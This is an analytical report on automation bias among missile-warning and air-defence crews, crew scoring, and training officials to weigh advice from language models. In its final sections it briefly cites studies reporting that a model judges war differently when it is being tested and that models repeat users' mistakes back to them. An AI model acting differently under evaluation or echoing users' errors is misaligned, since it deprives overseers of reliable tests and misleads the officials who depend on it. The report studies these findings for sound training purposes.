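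The false track resembles the imaginary missiles of 1980, and the officer did intend to take more time over it. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. He erred more in predicting what the computer would do next than in believing it. Failure-exposure training like that tested in Berlin might not have helped him, because it teaches people to check an aid's answers. He needed to practice giving that exact order with the system in each mode and seeing the result.

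An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. His research team traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

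Trusting the computer had also brought benefits. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as hits and the ninth as a probable hit. No ballistic missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If operators had worked through every track by hand, they might have saved both aircraft but let a missile through. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training, but it did not propose giving up automation.

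The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, reacted more drastically. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the ban did no harm. But it shows that an organization can overcorrect after a failure just as an individual can, with much larger consequences if it is unlucky.

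### What the Army changed

Hawley credits the Army with finally accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Trainees now learn how to question the system to confirm or contradict its classification of a track. This is close to what one would recommend based on the Berlin experiments.

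The reforms still had clear limits when Hawley wrote in 2017. Training was not much longer than before and fell short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complex job. Soldiers moved on before becoming really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had the same sort of incidents, especially when unscripted events put them in situations they had not trained for.

That last observation is the most worrying because it suggests that crews had learned to recognize the failures of 2003 without becoming much better at spotting new ones. The Army's own board had criticized the earlier training for "rote drills". A reenactment of the Tornado incident can become a rote drill too, once every trainee knows that the descending missile is really an aircraft. Instructors should vary the cause, the display and the correct answer so that trainees have to check each time.

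Hawley writes as an insider whose warnings the Army ignored, and he gives no error rates. But others were worried too. The commandant of the Army's air-defense school asked for a study of how to identify training needs for highly automated systems. The resulting report, *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, cites growing concern that existing training was inadequate.

Training also cannot supply controls that the designers left out. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence a decision short of stopping it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy group ARI, goes further and calls the brittleness and opacity of such systems "upstream design problems, not operator problems". That is right about the broad missile criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode, but less convincing as a general rule. The training of the Patriot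 crew that shot down the Tornado discouraged the delay that would probably have exposed the error, and the Army could have changed that training without changing the software.

### Aegis and the Navy's approach

The Navy's Aegis system, which the Vincennes carried, can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy manuals warn sailors that equipment may fail and make them responsible for the result.

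The study is only partly right to present Vincennes as the opposite failure to Patriot, with a crew rejecting a computer's correct answer. Aegis had also labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy". The officers who accepted the false reports of a descent mostly did so because they trusted their colleagues, not because they had weighed the computer's answer and decided against it.

One of the manuals that Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of the Navy's caution could still lead a sailor who doubts the identification equipment to draw the wrong conclusion when no correct reply comes. Published in 1991, three years after Vincennes, it tells sailors that the equipment may be malfunctioning and that they should get other units to look at the contact. But if time is short and there is still no correct reply, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew made the same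 inference about the Tornado.

This evidence is not enough to rank the two approaches. The study covers a handful of disasters over decades, in different wars and with different targets, and does not report how many correct decisions each service's crews made. The Navy's preference for human judgment has not ended its accidents. One of its cruisers has since shot down an American fighter, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

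### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

Patriot and Aegis crews work with one system for months, but people who get advice from an algorithm they hardly know may rely on their general beliefs about AI to decide how far to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan.

Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and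 whether the advice was correct.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who have learned a little about a subject. They conclude that novices are somewhat averse to algorithms, people with some knowledge rely on them too much, and the best informed are the most balanced.

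The hump is real but small, and changing an answer was not necessarily an error, since half the advice was correct. The best-informed people changed their answers even less often than the novices, which might mean good judgment or just stubbornness. Another result suggests good judgment, because among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

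The experiment has two limitations for trainers. It didn't assign people to learn about AI, so those with more knowledge may have differed in other ways. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would average 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Warning officers know their task far better, so they may be less inclined to accept it. In this experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got everything wrong.

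The result raises a doubt about short courses. A one-hour briefing might move officers from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which reliance peaked. It would be safer to have trainees use the aid, see it fail and find out why, although the survey did not test any course.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who receive some instruction in AI as well as military training. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

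| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. The last two estimates of that risk, 18.2% and 8.3%, adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the whole difference. Still, the cadets made only 20 such errors in total, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The difference could also reflect the kind of student West Point admits rather than what it teaches. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training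 was the cause.

The paper also concludes that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, because both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates aversion a great deal. The paper says the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 analyzed. The count seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping a correct answer would count as rejecting the advice. Participants may still have been somewhat averse to algorithms, but the 45% figure doesn't measure how much.

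Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. However, the experimenters had set the adviser's accuracy at random, so it was wrong just as often under either description. The cadets had no way to learn that the description didn't predict its accuracy, though preferring a tested system would be sensible in real service.

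The Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable, which was true against ballistic missiles. But they lacked its record on the targets it was most likely to misidentify, such as a friendly aircraft descending with a failed transponder. An instructor can give trainees that record case by case, and let them see the aid do well on one kind of track and badly on another before asking how far they trust it.

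## Scoring crews on both kinds of error

An instructor needs the same kind of case-by-case record for the crew as for the computer. A single overall mark doesn't show whether a crew reports too readily, holds back, or can't tell attacks from false alarms, and each of these problems needs different training.

### Telling a poor crew from a biased one

Suppose three crews each go through 40 drills, 20 with an attack and 20 without. Crew A reports 19 of the attacks but raises 4 false alarms. Crew B reports 14 attacks and raises no false alarms. Crew C reports 14 attacks and raises 6 false alarms.

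Signal detection theory describes each record with two numbers: sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and bias, written c, which measures how reluctant a crew is to report. Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of attacks the crew reports, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of non-attacks it reports as attacks:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

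The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.645 and 20% becomes −0.842. Crew A's d′ is therefore 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49. Its c is −0.40, and the negative value means the crew reports readily. A positive c would mean it holds back.

Crew B's false-alarm rate of zero has no position on the curve. A common remedy is to count zero errors as half an error, which raises the rate to 2.5% and gives a d′ of 2.48 and a c of 0.72.

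| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks reported, out of 20 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 20 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct answers, out of 40 | 35 | 34 | 28 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Bias (c) | −0.40 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Crews A and B are equally good at telling attacks from harmless events, but they err in opposite directions. At that skill level and with a neutral threshold, either would report about 18 attacks and raise about 2 false alarms. Crew A should practise on harmless launches and equipment faults, and say what confirms a launch before reporting it. Crew B should practise on attacks that begin with weak or untidy data, and report a possible attack early. Crew C has no bias, so telling it to be bolder or more careful would only exchange one kind of error for the other. It has to learn the checks, such as asking a radar site whether its equipment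 is working.

An instructor who counted only missed attacks would send B and C to the same course. The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure, because it depends on how many of the drills are attacks. Crew A scores slightly higher than B when half the drills are attacks, but if only a quarter were attacks, the same error rates would give A about 84% and B about 92%.

The right threshold may not be neutral. In the standard model, d′ multiplied by c is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at which a crew starts to report. That ratio is about 0.4 for Crew A and 6 for Crew B. With the same illustrative costs as before, the earlier threshold formula gives a ratio of 100 for starting bombers' engines at peacetime odds and 0.1 in a crisis. If Crew B kept its drill threshold on duty, it would be far too quick to report in peacetime and too slow in a crisis. This is another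 reason for the instructor to state the odds before a drill.

The model also assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for non-attacks. Drills that mix clear launches with broken computers will not fit this assumption exactly, so small differences in d′ mean little.

### How many drills a claim requires

Forty drills give only a rough measure of sensitivity. The 95% margin of error is about 1.1 on Crew A's d′ and 1.3 on Crew B's, so the true gap between them could easily be more than 1. Even the large gap between B and C is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The margins on c are half as wide, so the drills are fairly good evidence that A and B have different thresholds.

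A crew with no false alarms on its record may still have a high false-alarm rate if it has had few trials. A crew that raises a false alarm in 1% of non-attacks has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A run of 300 without a false alarm therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that a crew's rate is below 1%. If the crew raises one false alarm, it needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Crew B raised no false alarms in 20 trials, which shows only that its rate is probably below 14%.

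The table assumes that a crew runs two sessions a month with four scenarios in each, three-quarters of them without an attack.

| Claim about the false-alarm rate | Clean non-attack drills needed | Time for one crew |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 5 months |
| Below 1% | 300 | 4 years |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | 42 years |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | 416 years |

Most crews would have changed members long before the four years ended. Pooling ten drills from each of thirty crews is much faster, but it supports a claim about the average crew, not about each one. A crew that raised a false alarm in one out of ten non-attack drills would still have a 35% chance of completing ten such drills without one. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 runs of a script everyone knows are closer to one trial than to 300.

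Even a 1% rate of false declarations would be too high for missile warning. NORAD evaluated 255 possible threats in 1983, so at that rate it would have declared two or three false attacks that year. A crew with that workload would have to complete about 76,000 drills without a false declaration to show that it would declare fewer than one false attack a century.

Real watches provide better evidence about false declarations than drills do. NORAD did not declare an attack in any of its 999 possible threats, which suggests a false-declaration rate below about 0.3%, though most were probably easy cases. But because none was a real attack, they provide no evidence about misses.

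Drills are therefore most useful for measuring misses and for testing crews on the hard false alarms that rarely occur on watch. If a crew gets a fifth of the hard cases wrong, an instructor can learn a good deal by testing it on forty. The result can show whether training has helped, though it will not predict how often the crew errs on duty.

### How the United States grades its crews

The U.S. Space Force sets out its general rules for crews in *Space Force Guidance Memorandum SPFGM2025-01, Spacecrew Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2025). The memorandum was due to lapse by 24 November 2026, so a successor may have changed the details.

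An evaluator gives each task one of three grades: Q for meeting the standard, Q- for a marginal performance that did no harm, and U for unsatisfactory. The crew member then receives an overall rating of Q1 (highly qualified), Q2 (qualified) or Q3 (unqualified). A single U on a critical task means a Q3. Crew members rated Q3 may work only under an instructor's supervision until they meet their commander's requirements. They retrain and take another evaluation, which must include every task they failed. The highest rating they can earn on it is Q2.

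Crew members must pass an evaluation at least once a year to stay qualified for combat duty, and evaluators must tell them about it in advance. That is fair, but it means the tests measure how well people perform when they know someone is watching. A complacent operator could do well on such a test and still check too little on an ordinary night.

More detailed manuals apply the rules to particular systems. Combat Forces Command's *RG-1* (2026) covers crews who operate a reconnaissance satellite system, and the command's *Defensive Cyberspace Operations for Space (DCO-S)* (2025) covers crews who protect space systems from cyberattack. No equivalent manual for missile warning appears to be public. The reconnaissance manual includes the standards for only three sample tasks because the full list is classified.

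The 2011 Strategic Command rulebook mentions ten measures of the warning system's performance, but they are blacked out in the released copy. Hayes thinks they include how quickly a report arrived, how long dual phenomenology took and how much warning time remained. If Hayes is right, most of them measure how well the system handles real launches and show little about how often crews report launches that did not happen.

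People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether missile-warning evaluations penalize false reports and missed events equally. Under the general rules, the grade depends on how much harm an error does, not on whether the crew acted needlessly or failed to act. But the reconnaissance manual lists performing tasks "when not required" among the errors that earn only a Q- if operations did not suffer. A false report in a simulator never affects real operations, so an evaluator of warning crews would have to judge what the report would have caused outside the simulator.

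The definitions may also favor reporting. The Space Force memorandum defines a critical task as one that leads "directly to mission failure" if done wrong. The 2011 rulebook uses the same term for a missed launch but not for a false report. If evaluators combine these definitions, an operator would lose their qualification for one missed launch but might keep it after a false report. This is an inference from documents two commands wrote fourteen years apart, and classified standards may well correct the imbalance.

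If they do not, the incentive could do serious damage. To catch 99% of attacks, a crew with Crew A's sensitivity would have to raise a false alarm in about 44% of non-attacks. That rate would be far too high for nuclear attack warning.

More detail is public about the rules for nuclear launch crews. These crews work in underground control centers and fire land-based missiles if ordered to, but do not judge whether an attack is under way. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024) uses the same grades and makes a U in any critical area an automatic Q3. It sets strict time limits for tasks where lateness would do definite harm. Such limits would suit warning crews too.

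A launch crew's wrong report to an outside agency can also be forgiven if the crew corrects it within the time limit. Such a rule would encourage warning crews to correct themselves quickly, but it could also teach them to report before checking. An evaluator should therefore note what other command posts would have done before the correction reached them.

Neither set of rules requires many different tests. The missile command requires each unit to keep at least two evaluation scripts in use and to retire each within six months. The reconnaissance manual requires at least two scripts for each type of evaluation and crew position, with 30% of the tasks differing between them. The minimum of two scripts is enough to check whether someone knows the procedures, but far too few to estimate the rate of a rare error.

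### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a nuclear proficiency test. The officers shared answers by cell phone, and four of them led the cheating, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. Of the 79 officers whose conduct investigators described, 67 had received answers or other information about the test, four had only sent answers, three had asked for information without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

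Other published totals are higher. The Air Force implicated 100 officers but could not substantiate the allegations against nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. The other 91 were all lieutenants and captains.

The Air Force put much of the blame on how it used the tests. At a briefing that March, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James described an unhealthy environment in which officers felt driven to score 100% when the standard was 90%, and commanders sometimes used the scores as the "sole differentiator" in deciding whom to promote. The investigation report found that leaders had sent "conflicting messages" by pressing for high scores "while tacitly condoning" rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. It found no commander who had known about the specific forms of cheating, but the Air Force fired nine commanders and allowed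 the head of the missile wing to resign.

Two other Air Force reviews looked at the missile force that year. One drew on interviews with 835 airmen at the three missile bases and a survey of another 1,800, while the other focused on how crews trained and took tests. All three inquiries reached largely the same conclusions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

After the cheating came to light, Strategic Command ordered the whole missile force to retake the test. Of the 472 officers who retook it, 95.6% passed, in line with past results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. Most officers could evidently pass honestly, which supports James's view that the pressure was to be perfect rather than just to pass. The match with past results is less reassuring, because cheating may have inflated those results.

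The inquiries could not isolate the effect of harsh testing because they had no similar base with gentler rules for comparison. Three of the four ringleaders were also under investigation for drug use, so some of the trouble may have had other causes. Still, the case is good evidence that when careers depend on a score, people will find ways to raise it without improving their skill.

This evidence is only indirect, because warning crews do a different job, but they could cheat in a similar way, for instance by telling the next crew which scenario contains the attack. Three hundred drills without an error would then not show how well crews judge alarms. Fear of punishment may also affect how a crew behaves on duty, especially if NORAD did remove a crew for deciding too slowly, as Bruce Blair reported.

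The launch crews' current rules reduce the pressure for perfect scores. The main written exam is open-book, and an officer needs 85% to pass, or 17 of 20 questions. A perfect score no longer stands out on the officer's evaluation form, which records only a pass or a fail. Officers must still score 100% on the emergency steps they have to know from memory, which is reasonable because the list is short and lives may depend on it. Giving or receiving improper help is now explicitly an offense under military law.

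Launch crews also review their own performance after a simulator test, and an evaluator may not penalize them for an error that only they noticed. Warning crews would benefit from the same protection, because an instructor can't learn from a mistake that the crew hides. The Space Force offers some of this protection by waiving further remedial work when people identify their own error and understand its cause.

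The Space Force already requires evaluators to record each error and, if apparent, its cause. For warning crews, evaluators could also record whether the error was a miss, a false report or a late report, and what odds of attack the crew had been told to assume. If the Space Force kept these records separate from promotion decisions and pooled them over several years, it could measure both kinds of error without requiring perfect scores.

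## Preparing officials to use advice from language models

Officials who take advice from a language model can make two errors similar to those of a warning crew: they can follow the advice when it is wrong, or reject it when it is right. A language model is software, such as ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text how to write answers to questions. A *language-model adviser* is a language model that officials ask for assessments or recommendations. Counting both errors is as important for these officials as for crews, but it is harder because often no clear event, such as a missile landing or not, shows whether the official or the model was right.

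### Official use and the rules on training

The US Department of Defense offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. By June 2026, about 1.5 million people there were using it (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In September, a senior official said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff may use the military version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*), so an assessment drawn from secret intelligence would need a different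 system.

Most of this use is probably ordinary office work. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has encouraged it, and Hale reports that officials boasted of writing reports to Congress with language models. A task force is also building the tools into the routines of Army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. People can carry habits from office work into a crisis, such as accepting a summary without checking it.

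Some AI systems are already much closer to combat decisions. During the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An AI system also advised 23 two-star generals in a US Army War College wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific, according to War Room (2024), the college's online journal.

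Comparable figures for foreign ministries are hard to find. A diplomat could plausibly use a model to summarize cables or predict another government's reaction, but the case for training diplomats rests more on that possibility than on documented use in a crisis.

International commitments on training are vague. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what military AI can and cannot do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also called for measures against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote both passages, neither of which sets a number of training hours, a test or a pass mark. Both concern military systems, so they probably don't cover a diplomat who asks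 a chatbot whether a neighbor is about to invade. West Point teaches future lieutenants about AI, but that teaching doesn't reach ministers' advisers.

### When the advice is wrong

The most relevant trial of trained professionals comes from medicine. Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases. A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a trainer or researcher plants to see whether people catch it.

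Physicians who received flawed advice from a language model scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other physicians, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The group given flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

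Those averages understate the harm of each bad answer because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of instruction did not make physicians safe from bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show that partly wrong advice is worse than none, because no group worked without advice.

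*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people without an adviser. The researchers gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

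People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the adviser solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, and those given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. But if the adviser were right half the time, people who had it would still average about 51%, slightly better than people working alone, probably because many people would have reached the same wrong answers without help. A model that makes mistakes people would not make themselves could do more harm.

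A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the adviser, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Participants under the time limit who used the adviser at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when its advice was right and 12% when it was wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair because these people had chosen to rely on the adviser, but it suggests that an adviser will be most useful and most dangerous when officials are in a hurry.

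The third experiment is the most encouraging for trainers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

| When people consulted the adviser | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants followed fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones. Their sensitivity to bad advice rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, using the formula for scoring crews and counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more skeptical, but they still followed 58% of the wrong answers.

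Shaw and Nave cannot separate the effects of feedback and pay, and a course for officials would probably offer only feedback. Their adviser was also wrong so often that feedback quickly showed it was unreliable. An official whose adviser is wrong once in a hundred cases would nearly always learn that following it was right. Feedback after every case could then teach complacency, as in searches for rare targets.

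### When people reject good advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close copy of a real AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the personnel showed strong aversion to the algorithm, particularly when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion.

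Reluctance to approve a strike is not necessarily under-reliance. To show that people reject good advice, an experiment must include cases where the advice is clearly good, and a strike that may kill many civilians often has no agreed right answer. The study mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds, which would suggest far too much trust. But Kahn and colleagues think early reporting of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong.

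Studies in education measure under-reliance more directly, though the stakes are much lower. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors given correct AI suggestions were wrong more often than people recruited online when the suggestions were presented in certain ways.

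Experience helps people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Neither this study nor the Israeli one used a language model, so they are better evidence of how professionals respond to a machine's judgment than of how they respond to its prose.

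Together with the tutors' results, this suggests that experts are more likely to reject a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. A senior diplomat may reject a false claim about a country the diplomat knows well, but also a correct warning that contradicts twenty years of experience. A trainer who counts only how often officials follow wrong advice would rate this diplomat highly despite the rejected warning.

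### Wording, confidence and sources

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people are less likely to follow a wrong answer that opens with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the exact wording. But a model can sound certain when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) traces this partly to training based on users' preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. Officials therefore shouldn't treat a model's confident tone the way NORAD's commander would treat a radar site's report of "high confidence", which had an agreed meaning.

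Marking the uncertain parts of an answer is not a reliable remedy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty markings on individual words or parts of words, on relationships between facts, and on the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking relationships made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves. An official who sees one sentence of an assessment flagged as doubtful may also skip their own checks, assuming that someone has already checked the other sentences.

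*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large preregistered experiment on the effects of explanations and sources. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, which summarizes this line of research, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can also raise trust when they give the answer little support, so a citation helps only if the official opens it and finds the claim there.

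The form of an explanation also affects how well people use a language model's advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each judged 20 real cases with help from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Officials might therefore do better to ask for the steps behind an assessment than for a list of options. However, an official may have only other reports to check each step against, whereas a radiologist has the scan.

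### What the advice is like

Language models behave too differently in simulated crises for officials to learn one simple correction. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which models chose among 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, but one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By contrast, *Artificial Instinct*, by Jaffer and Jones, describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which the human players escalated while the AI played defensively.

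An official who had learned that "AI is too aggressive" would have adjusted the Taiwan advice in the wrong direction. Officials need to see how the model they use responds to cases like their own. Even this may mislead them. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a model's judgments about war can change when it is being tested. A ministry should therefore compare the model's answers in drills with those it gives in ordinary work.

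### Which crew methods carry over

The most promising method to borrow is letting trainees experience an adviser's failures during practice, as in the process-control experiments. The evidence for instruction alone is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a model. But it also cites a 2025 study that, according to its title, found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The Pakistani physicians had received much longer instruction and were still vulnerable.

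Practising with one kind of failure may not prepare officials for another, so a drill should include several. The language model could misdate a report, mistake an exercise for a mobilization, invent a quotation or leave out the one cable that contradicts its conclusion. Omissions are especially important to include, because an official who checks every sentence in the answer will still not find what is missing. Some errors should exaggerate the danger and others understate it.

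Officials can also commit to a judgment before they see the advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites research in which prompting people to think before accepting a recommendation reduced over-reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that this takes extra effort. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. A ministry could adapt this exercise by having officials record a judgment before and after consulting the chatbot, so that an instructor could see what the advice changed.

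Writing down a judgment does not stop people from changing it. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then recorded an answer to a question about how many soldiers' lives to risk to save civilians. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended putting civilians first, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive.

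The cadets' question had no right answer, so changing an answer was not an error. Asking the same people three times may have hinted that the researchers expected a change. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing beforehand made the cadets steadier. But it suggests that the order in which officials hear advice can influence a decision. A trainer should ask for a reason along with the judgment, so that an official who changes course has to identify the new fact that justified the change.

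Officials should also keep their judgment out of the questions they type. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that models repeated users' mistakes back to them, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Training in AI literacy and question writing reduced direct copying but did not eliminate it. If an official writes "I think this is a bluff; do you agree?", a yes is very weak evidence. It is better to supply the reports and ask what they show.

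The crews' most reliable check was to query the sensors directly. For officials, the closest equivalent is to read the original reports on which the advice is based. A trainer can test whether they do this by attaching to some seeded errors a real citation that does not support the claim, and recording who opens it. Officials will need practice at checking, because people rely more on a machine as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

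Officials can use original reports to check a model's factual claims, but not to confirm that its advice will work. They can check a model's claim that a rival has moved two brigades by looking for the movement order or the satellite image. If the model recommends a public ultimatum, no report can show beforehand whether the rival will back down. Bad advice may be hard to identify even afterwards. If the government issues the ultimatum and the rival withdraws, the advice may have been right, or the rival may have been about to withdraw anyway. A crew can learn from the alarms of June 1980 because investigators found the faulty chip, but after many crisis decisions, no one can establish whether the advice was right.

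Asking a second model is a much weaker safeguard than dual phenomenology. Two models may have learned the same false claim from the same texts, or may be reading the same mistaken intelligence report, in which case they count as one source, like two displays fed by one computer. Colleagues may not be independent either. Defense One (2026) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warning that language models can make their users think more alike. If five analysts draft their assessments with the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

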